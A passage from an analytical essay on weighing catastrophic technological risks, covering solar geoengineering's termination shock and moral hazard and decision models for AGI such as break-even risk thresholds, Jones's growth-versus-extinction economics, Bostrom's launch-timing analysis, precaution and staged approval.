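The estimate depends heavily on how well people cope with heat by 2080. If they neither grew richer nor adapted, each degree of cooling would prevent 21 deaths per 100,000 instead of 4. But in a second model, which simulated actual particles injected at four latitudes, cooling had almost no effect on temperature deaths in the 2050s. After including the effects of pollution and ozone loss, Harding and colleagues found a net increase of 2 deaths per 100,000 in the 2040s but a net decrease of 8 by the end of the century, so starting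 early might increase deaths at first.

In *Air quality impacts of stratospheric aerosol injections are likely small*, Wang, Visioni and colleagues (2026) criticise the first model's method because dimming the sun doesn't reproduce the chemistry of particles or their effect on winds. They ran ten simulations that combined the particles, the air chemistry and the climate. In the simulated 2060s, geoengineering caused about 14,000 more deaths a year from fine particles and prevented about 14,000 from ozone near the ground. Most of the change in fine particles came from dust and other material that shifted with the weather, and little came from falling sulphate. Across the ten runs, the change in pollution deaths ranged from a 1.9% fall to a 1.5% rise, so it is uncertain whether geoengineering would increase or reduce them. The change is small either way, which supports Harding and colleagues'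 harm figure but doesn't narrow the much wider range for heat and cold.

The comparison leaves out deaths from floods, failed harvests and conflict, with or without geoengineering, and it assumes that the programme runs as planned. Harding and colleagues warn that a favourable ratio isn't enough to justify deployment.

### Termination shock and the double catastrophe

If injections stopped permanently, the climate would return within one or two decades to roughly the state it would have been in without them, with at least half of the masked warming coming back in the first decade. If a programme had been masking 1°C, temperatures would rise by 0.5°C or more in ten years, on top of the warming from emissions. The planet now warms by about 0.35°C a decade. Farmers might not know which crops to plant, and some ecosystems could collapse because species couldn't move or adapt fast enough.

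The size of the shock depends on how much warming the particles offset. The Royal Society expects a sudden stop would cause faster warming than in recent decades if a programme was offsetting 0.4°C or more. A pause of a few months to a year should do little harm if injections then resume.

Baum accepts that responsible operators would have every reason to continue. His concern is a "double catastrophe", in which a war or pandemic stops the injections and rapid warming then hits people who are already struggling to survive. He cites a yearly chance of nuclear war between 0.1% and 1%. If that chance, p, stays constant, the chance of at least one nuclear war in a century is

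1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰,

or about 9.5% at the low end and 63% at the high end.

These figures are the chance of a double catastrophe only if the programme masks a lot of warming throughout the century and every nuclear war would halt the injections for long enough to matter. If only one nuclear war in four did so, the range would fall to between 2.5% and 22%. Baum assumed that particles stay up for five to ten years, but the Royal Society's figure is one to two, so survivors would have less time to restart the injections than he thought.

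A large nuclear war might also fill the sky with smoke and cause a nuclear winter. The geoengineering particles would add to the cold at first. By the time the smoke cleared, those particles would be gone too, and the survivors would face rapid warming after years of failed harvests.

The risk of an abrupt stop could cancel out the lives that geoengineering saves. As a rough illustration, suppose it saves 400,000 lives a year but has a 1% chance each year of stopping abruptly. The expected benefit disappears if the sudden warming would kill 40 million people, because 1% of 40 million is 400,000. With a 0.1% chance, the warming would have to kill 400 million. Nobody has a good estimate of the real toll, which would depend on how much warming had been masked and on the state of the world at the time.

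### Whether backups would be enough

Tang and Kemp (2024), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, looked for ways stratospheric particles could contribute to a global catastrophe, which they define partly as the loss of 10–25% of the world's people. They found no direct effect on ecosystems that seemed able to do this, though they couldn't rule one out. The greatest danger they identified is latent, meaning it stays hidden until another disaster exposes it. Geoengineering would make the likely outcomes of climate change milder and some unlikely ones much worse.

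On this account, the risk is systemic because the planet's temperature would depend on aircraft, satellites, power grids and governments all continuing to work. A severe solar storm could damage the aircraft, satellites and power grids at once. Published estimates of the chance of such a storm over about a decade range from 0.46% to 20.3%. A pandemic could ground the crews, and hackers could attack the control systems. Each failure would also make it harder for governments to repair the others.

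Critics say the risk of termination shock is overblown. They argue that no country would want to stop, and that governments would have several months to restart because the particles already in the air would linger. Other countries could keep spare aircraft and stocks of material. Critics also argue that the programme would be cheap enough to resume even after an economic collapse, and that governments could phase it out gradually as carbon dioxide fell.

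Tang and Kemp reply that governments don't reliably do what is cheap and sensible. They cite an estimate that three billion extra doses of Covid-19 vaccine would have been worth $17.4 trillion and cost at most $120 billion, yet production stayed too low. They accept that backups could protect a programme from terrorists or ordinary natural disasters, but doubt that any would survive a global catastrophe. A gradual phase-out would take decades, and the danger would remain during that time.

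The critics are probably right about a programme that masks a few tenths of a degree, since even its complete failure would be tolerable. Their case is much weaker for a programme that masks several degrees, which would need backups that work after a nuclear war. Tang and Kemp themselves expect a small, well-coordinated programme to be mostly harmless and beneficial, but they doubt it would stay small under governments, which would be most tempted to use geoengineering when warming was extreme and cooperation poor.

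ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) provides some evidence for that doubt. It describes two studies of how governments might negotiate over climate cooling. Strategic competition and national sovereignty tended to outweigh climate concerns, and the negotiators often overlooked scientific experts.

### Whether the option weakens emissions cuts

Governments and companies might cut emissions more slowly if they expected somebody to cool the planet later. Researchers call this mitigation deterrence, or moral hazard. It would do serious harm even if nobody ever used solar geoengineering.

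The direct evidence is mildly reassuring. Erbach cites a behavioural experiment with almost 2,300 participants that found information about solar geoengineering changed neither people's behaviour nor the climate policies they said they preferred. Ministers or oil executives might have responded differently, and their decisions matter far more than those of a typical participant.

Erbach also finds no evidence that the prospect of geoengineering explains why emissions keep rising. The UN climate talks stall even though geoengineering has never been on their formal agenda. In November 2026, the COP31 conference closed without agreeing on its main decision, and the draft didn't mention fossil fuels.

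The evidence on the other side mostly concerns motives. Tang and Kemp point out that fossil fuel companies would gain from presenting geoengineering as a reason to keep burning their products, and later from pressing for more particles. The French Academy's objection to research rests partly on the same fear. Neither has shown that geoengineering is already deterring emissions cuts, but a weak effect today would be poor evidence about the future, because no government yet offers large-scale cooling as a real alternative. The temptation to put off cuts should grow as the technology gets closer to use.

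Even a modest effect would make the other risks worse. If the prospect of cooling delayed emissions cuts by ten years, and the planet kept warming at 0.35°C a decade, a programme would have to mask about a third of a degree more warming to reach the same temperature. That extra cooling alone is close to the amount whose sudden loss the Royal Society expects would cause unusually fast warming. A government could promise to use geoengineering only alongside emissions cuts, but the programme would outlast that government by decades, and later governments could abandon the cuts while continuing to release particles.

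## Turning benefits and risks into a decision

A panel could agree on every benefit and every probability and still not know whether the benefit was worth the risk. Baum uses the term "great downside dilemma" for the choice of whether to use a technology that might greatly improve life or end civilisation. He compares it to deciding whether to play Russian roulette for a million dollars. Most people would refuse, but someone who was broke and had an illness they couldn't afford to treat might reasonably accept. On his account, the decision depends on how large the prize and the risk are, and on how bad life would be otherwise.

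In 1945 some of the physicists behind the first atomic bomb worried that the test explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought the chance exceptionally small but wrote that further work on the subject was "highly desirable", and the test went ahead. They could at least estimate the risk from known physics, which nobody can do for AGI.

### The break-even rule

Baum imagines an AGI that is equally likely to kill everyone or to double the human population without making anyone's life worse. The expected population is the same with or without it. He asks whether humanity should therefore be indifferent to building it, and whether a 51% chance of the good outcome would be enough to go ahead. He doesn't answer either question.

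Set the value of the future without the technology at 1. Success multiplies that value by 1 + g, and failure, which has probability p, reduces it to zero. The gamble is worth taking if

(1 − p)(1 + g) > 1, which means p < g/(1 + g).

| Gain if the technology works | Highest acceptable chance of losing everything |
|---|---|
| One hundredth | 1% |
| One tenth | 9% |
| Doubling | 50% |
| Tenfold increase | 90% |
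| Thousandfold increase | 99.9% |

The rule is sensible for small gains, because the acceptable risk is about the same size as the gain, but it looks reckless for enormous ones. Hardly anyone would accept a 99.9% chance of extinction, however large the gain. Repeating the gamble makes the problem worse. A civilisation that took Baum's even bet ten times in a row would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving, even though its expected population would stay the same.

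### The danger of going without

Baum then supposes that humanity has a 60% chance of dying out from something else if it doesn't build AGI. Call that background risk b. If a successful AGI would remove it, the condition becomes

(1 − p)(1 + g) > 1 − b, or p < 1 − (1 − b)/(1 + g).

Even with no other benefit (g = 0), an AGI with a 50% chance of killing everyone would now be worth launching, because it would raise the chance of survival from 40% to 50%. If it also doubled the value of the future, the highest acceptable risk would be 80%.

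This depends on AGI removing the other dangers. If it left them as they were, the chance of surviving both AGI and the other dangers would be 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, which is half the 40% chance without AGI. The experts on the LEAP panel don't seem to expect AGI to provide much protection against the other dangers.

The example also makes the choice look like now or never. If the 60% danger were spread evenly over 300 years, waiting 20 years for a safer AGI would carry only about a 6% chance of disaster. Baum concludes from the comparison that reducing poverty and climate change would also make a dangerous AGI less tempting, because desperate people take greater risks.

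### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The break-even rule doesn't show how to value the gain. Much of what people hope for from AGI is wealth, and an extra $10,000 matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. The Stanford economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, built this into a model in which AI makes consumption grow at a rate r but carries an extinction risk δ each year. After T years,

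consumption per person is c = c₀e^(rT), and the chance of having survived is e^(−δT).

Running the AI for one more year adds growth of r but costs a chance δ of losing everyone's future. Society should stop when the two balance, at

v(c) = r/δ, where v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c).

Here u(c) is the wellbeing a person gets from consumption c, and u′(c) is the extra wellbeing from a little more consumption. So v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. It rises as people get richer, because a year of life brings them more wellbeing and extra consumption adds less.

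Jones supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year at a 1% annual risk of extinction, so r/δ = 10 and society should run the AI until v rises from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c if γ = 1.

The constant ū makes being alive better than being dead, which counts as zero. With γ = 1, v rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years and carries a 33% risk of extinction. With γ = 2, v = 7c − 1, so a 57% rise in consumption is enough, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% risk. With γ = 3, the risk is 2%.

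If the annual risk were 2% instead of 1%, r/δ would be 5. Since v is already above that, at 6, society shouldn't start at all for any of these values of γ. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up", so his model can't settle whether to build AGI and is more useful for finding out which assumptions matter.

In a second version the whole risk comes at once, when society adopts the AI. The highest acceptable risk is

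1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI),

where U is the total wellbeing of everyone, now and later, with later years counting for less. This is the break-even rule again, with U(with AI)/U(without AI) in place of 1 + g. Jones's results are:

| Value of γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
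| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Even infinite consumption could justify only a 7.1% risk because, with γ = 2, wellbeing can never exceed 7 on a scale where an average American today is at 6. If wellbeing rose from 6 to 7 at once, the break-even risk would be 1/7, or about 14%. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually provide much of that gain without AI, which halves the break-even risk.

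Economists mostly use values of γ above 1, and Jones finds the results for values at or below 1 unappealing. A single cut-off also obscures a conflict between the interests of rich and poor people, since the poor have more to gain from growth and could reasonably accept more risk.

### Longer lives and future generations

Halving the death rate, which in the model doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, raises the acceptable risk far more than infinite wealth does. With γ = 3, the acceptable risk rises from 1.9% to 26.5%. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, and for the person who dies, cancer is as bad as being killed by an AI. The economic case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mainly on medicine, and nobody has shown that AGI would halve death rates.

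Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. He acknowledges that many people disagree. If a tenth of humanity died, the rest could carry on, but extinction would also prevent any future generations from being born. Anyone who counts that loss should accept less risk.

Giving more weight to future people can raise or lower the acceptable level of risk. For infinite consumption with γ = 3, it lowers Jones's cut-off from 2.6% to 0.9% if AI has no effect on death rates, because there is a longer future to lose. If AI halves the death rate, it raises the cut-off from 27% to 91%.

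The 91% comes mostly from population growth. Jones discounts the future at a rate equal to people's impatience, minus the birth rate, plus the death rate, which in this example is 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it. A future discounted at a constant rate is worth 1 divided by that rate, so AI makes it about 11 times as valuable, which justifies a risk of up to 1 − 1/11, or 91%. The birth rate stays the same while fewer people die, so the population grows faster for ever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, Jones finds that doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%. Both results assume that twice as many equally happy people are twice as good, which many philosophers reject.

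Society can also pay to reduce the risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from what governments already spend to prevent deaths, which implies that avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person. If the danger would arrive within 20 years, that value could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, provided the spending works. In most of the cases he modelled, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was worthwhile even with no weight given to future generations.

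### Bostrom on when to launch

The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. He thinks building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, is more like having risky surgery for a fatal condition, because everyone now alive will otherwise die anyway. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if medicine kept their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching increases life expectancy if

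(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, or p < 97%.

If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting might make the launch safer, but people die in the meantime. Suppose the risk starts at p₀ and safety research reduces it at a continuous rate s. With yearly death rates of m₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it, the best time to wait is

t = (1/s) ln[p₀(m₀ + s)/(m₀ − m₁)],

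or no time at all if this is negative. These are some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
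| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

About one person in 40 dies during each year of delay, so waiting stops being worthwhile once a year of research lowers the risk by less than roughly 2 percentage points. If the risk falls by a tenth of its current level each year, it reaches that point at about 19%. If safety research achieves nothing and the starting risk is 50%, discounting later years of life by 3% a year changes Bostrom's advice from launching now to never launching.

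Under his more detailed models, it is better to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. He expects researchers to learn fastest once they can study the actual system. He also warns that a badly designed pause might drive the work into secret programmes or become a permanent ban. He doesn't think his analysis supports any particular policy.

Bostrom makes clear that he counts only people who are alive now, and this is the most important limitation. If humanity could otherwise last another million years, a year's delay would lose about a millionth of the future, and waiting would be right if it lowered the risk by more than 0.0001 percentage points. Bostrom's calculation requires a reduction about 20,000 times larger. His earlier work had shown that even very long delays can be worthwhile if future generations count.

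In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects to leaving those generations out and doubts that the calculation reflects what living people want. He expects that most would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He may be right, but people who have never had the chance of a much longer life may not know how much they would risk for it.

### Precaution and risk-risk comparison

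Some assessors would avoid these calculations altogether and apply the precautionary principle. Its strong form puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a risk, and requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong form gives no guidance, because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. A gene drive might damage an ecosystem, but more children may die of malaria without it, so the principle would forbid both releasing it and holding it back.

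The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* contrasts the strong precautionary principle with a weak form, which covers only serious or irreversible damage and doesn't reverse the burden of proof. The weak form is easy to accept but doesn't settle how much precaution is enough.

Baum considers a stricter rule for solar geoengineering. If civilisation could survive ordinary warming but not the sudden warming that would follow if geoengineering stopped abruptly, it might be best not to use it, however painful the ordinary warming and however unlikely the stop. This rule is reasonable when one option really is survivable, but it can't decide between two options that could both end civilisation, as in his 60% example.

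A risk-risk comparison avoids Sunstein's objection by estimating the dangers on both sides, but McLaren (2023), in *Governing Emerging Solar Geoengineering*, explains how easily such a comparison can go wrong. The benefits should include only the climate harm that geoengineering would prevent, which is much less than the total harm from climate change. The risks should include any weakening of emissions cuts it causes. Assessors also tend to compare well-run geoengineering with badly run climate policy, when they should assume similar competence on both sides and compare worst cases with worst cases.

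McLaren also warns against treating geoengineering and more warming as the only options, since governments could cut emissions faster. Bostrom's surgery analogy could lead to the same mistake. A patient with a fatal condition should find out whether a drug could treat it before choosing surgery, and specialised medical AI might likewise provide some of the longer life that Bostrom expects from superintelligence.

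### Scoring on several criteria

Some losses are hard to express as deaths or dollars. In *How risky is it not to develop emerging technologies?*, Maynard (2016) suggests treating risk as a threat to anything people value, including their culture, self-worth and deeply held beliefs. He would count the loss from not developing a technology in the same way.

Multi-criteria scoring allows for this. The assessor rates each option on several criteria, gives criterion i a weight wᵢ so that the weights add up to 1, and adds up the weighted scores xᵢ:

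total = Σ wᵢxᵢ.

The Royal Society's 2009 scores for geoengineering show how much a ranking depends on the weight given to each criterion. With equal weights, stratospheric particles score slightly higher than air capture, but they score lower if safety counts for more than about 31% and the other three criteria share the rest equally. An assessor should therefore publish the weight at which the order changes, so that readers can decide whether their own would be above or below it.

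Scoring fails when a good mark on one criterion makes up for an intolerable mark on another. A technology's low cost shouldn't compensate for a serious chance that it ends civilisation. One solution is to reject any option below a minimum safety score before adding up the rest, but somebody still has to choose that minimum.

### Staged approval and Collingridge's dilemma

Regulators can sometimes avoid making the whole decision at once. Suppose a technology would make the future 20% better, and its risk of destroying everything is equally likely to be zero or 40%. The average risk is 20%, so using it straight away gives an expected value of 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, which is worse than doing without. If a safe trial could reveal which risk is the true one, society would use the technology only if the risk was zero, and the expected value would be

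0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.1.

If the trial is accurate and safe, and people act on the result, it turns a bad gamble into a good one. Real tests may be much less informative. In one of Bostrom's models, a system with a 10% risk of catastrophe passes a safety test 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time, so a single pass does little to tell them apart.

Stopping points need a risk limit that regulators set in advance. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested capping each AI company's existential risk at, for example, 1% a month. This cap is looser than it sounds, because a company at the limit for 30 months would have a 26% chance of causing an existential catastrophe.

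Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examined whether a government could promise both a similar cap and a delay of no more than 12 months, a limit meant to stop rivals catching up. In his scenario, safety research has to cut the final model's risk by a factor of about 57. That would take at least 17 of the 30 months available, even if the company devoted all its computing power to it. If the research were half as productive as he assumes, it would take more than 34 months, and the government would have to break one of its promises. Gan's figures are the AI Futures Project's judgements rather than measurements, and nobody knows how productive safety research is.

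*The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) describes a more general difficulty. Early in a technology's development, people can still change it easily but can't predict its effects on society. By the time they can see the effects, the technology may be too embedded to change. Collingridge put more emphasis on keeping technologies easy to correct than on improving forecasts.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that regulators have done better where they understood how the harm arises, even when the technology was new. They have done worse with broad, loosely defined capabilities and with harms that depend on how people respond. Somatic gene editing mostly belongs in the first group and AGI in the second.

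Staged approval fails when a technology spreads faster than anyone can detect the harm. If a gene drive spreads through a region in two years and its ecological damage takes three years to appear, it will be too late to prevent that damage by stopping further releases. The same is true of publishing an AI model's weights. The useful stopping point is before release, and McLaren would put some even earlier, such as before a large expansion of research.

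### Whether to use invented probabilities

McLaren warns against "arbitrary quantification" of risks such as war, and would rather people discuss how much those risks matter. This is reasonable, because officials may drop the caveats from a made-up 1% as they repeat it, and a formula can make a guess look like a measurement.

But people who refuse to give a number are still making a judgement about the risk. If a minister decides by expected value and approves a technology that would make the future 10% better, they are acting as if the chance of losing everything were below about 9%. Leaving that figure unstated makes it harder to challenge.

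It often helps to work out the threshold first, then consider whether the risk is clearly above or below it. As a rough illustration, the table compares four of Jones's thresholds with median forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The median probability of extinction from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070, was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts.

| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk | If the risk is 1% | If the risk is 6% |
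|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 3, infinite consumption, more weight on the future | 0.9% | Refuse | Refuse |
| γ = 3, 10% growth | 1.9% | Accept | Refuse |
| γ = 2, 10% growth | 4.9% | Accept | Refuse |
| γ = 3, 10% growth and half the death rate | 26.5% | Accept | Accept |

In the first and last rows, it doesn't matter which group of forecasters is right. An assessor might learn more there by examining the medical claims, or by asking how much future people should count, than by refining the probability.

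### Applying the methods to the five technologies

Four practical questions help to show which methods will work for a technology.

| Technology | What is the alternative? | Does delay buy information? | Can one actor proceed alone? | Can those at risk consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | Specialised AI, or AGI later | Yes, if researchers use the time for safety work | Yes, a leading company or state | No, everyone is at risk |
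| Autonomous weapons | Remote control, with a person approving each strike | About accuracy, but little about escalation | Yes, any capable army | No |
| Somatic editing | Drugs, transfusions or a donor transplant | Yes, from trials and follow-up | Not legally without a regulator | Yes |
| Heritable editing | Embryo selection, donated eggs or sperm, adoption | About the technique, but not about lifetime effects | Yes, one clinic | Parents can, descendants can't |
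| Gene drives | Bed nets, drugs and vaccines | Some, from cages and islands | Yes, one country | Local communities can, but neighbours may have no say |
| BCIs | Eye trackers, head-controlled mice, interpreters | Yes, from trials | Not legally for implants, but a state could impose headbands | Patients can, but employees may feel pressure |
| Solar geoengineering | Emissions cuts, adaptation and carbon removal | About the particles, but less about regional rainfall | Yes, one rich state | No |

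Consent is the most important factor in choosing a method. A patient considering a brain implant or a somatic edit can weigh the risk personally, so the panel mainly has to provide honest figures and the regulator can approve the treatment in stages. Nobody can weigh the risk of AGI or solar geoengineering on behalf of everyone exposed to it. Haggstrom thinks developers should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence. No institution could organise such a vote today, and a majority would still be imposing the risk on everyone else, including people not yet born. But Haggstrom's proposal is a fair challenge to Bostrom, whose paper doesn't discuss consent.

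A careful collective decision may fail when one actor can proceed alone. Suppose solar geoengineering would do more harm than good, and each of ten states able to start it has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Competition adds to the problem, because an actor that takes the risk doesn't bear all the harm. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares rival AGI developers with a planner who counts the losses of both, and finds that competition speeds up the race and raises the risk of catastrophe. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), companies in a large enough market race towards AGI even though they expect reaching it to leave them worse off. Better estimates won't stop a race like that, so governments would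 also need rules that bind every competitor.

Delaying a decision is easiest to defend when it lets people learn more and there is a tolerable alternative. In 2014 Baum thought that neither solar geoengineering nor AGI required an immediate decision. The decision on solar geoengineering can still wait, since governments can cut emissions while researchers improve their models. This is much less true of AGI, because companies are already trying to build it, and waiting helps only if they use the time to make it safer.
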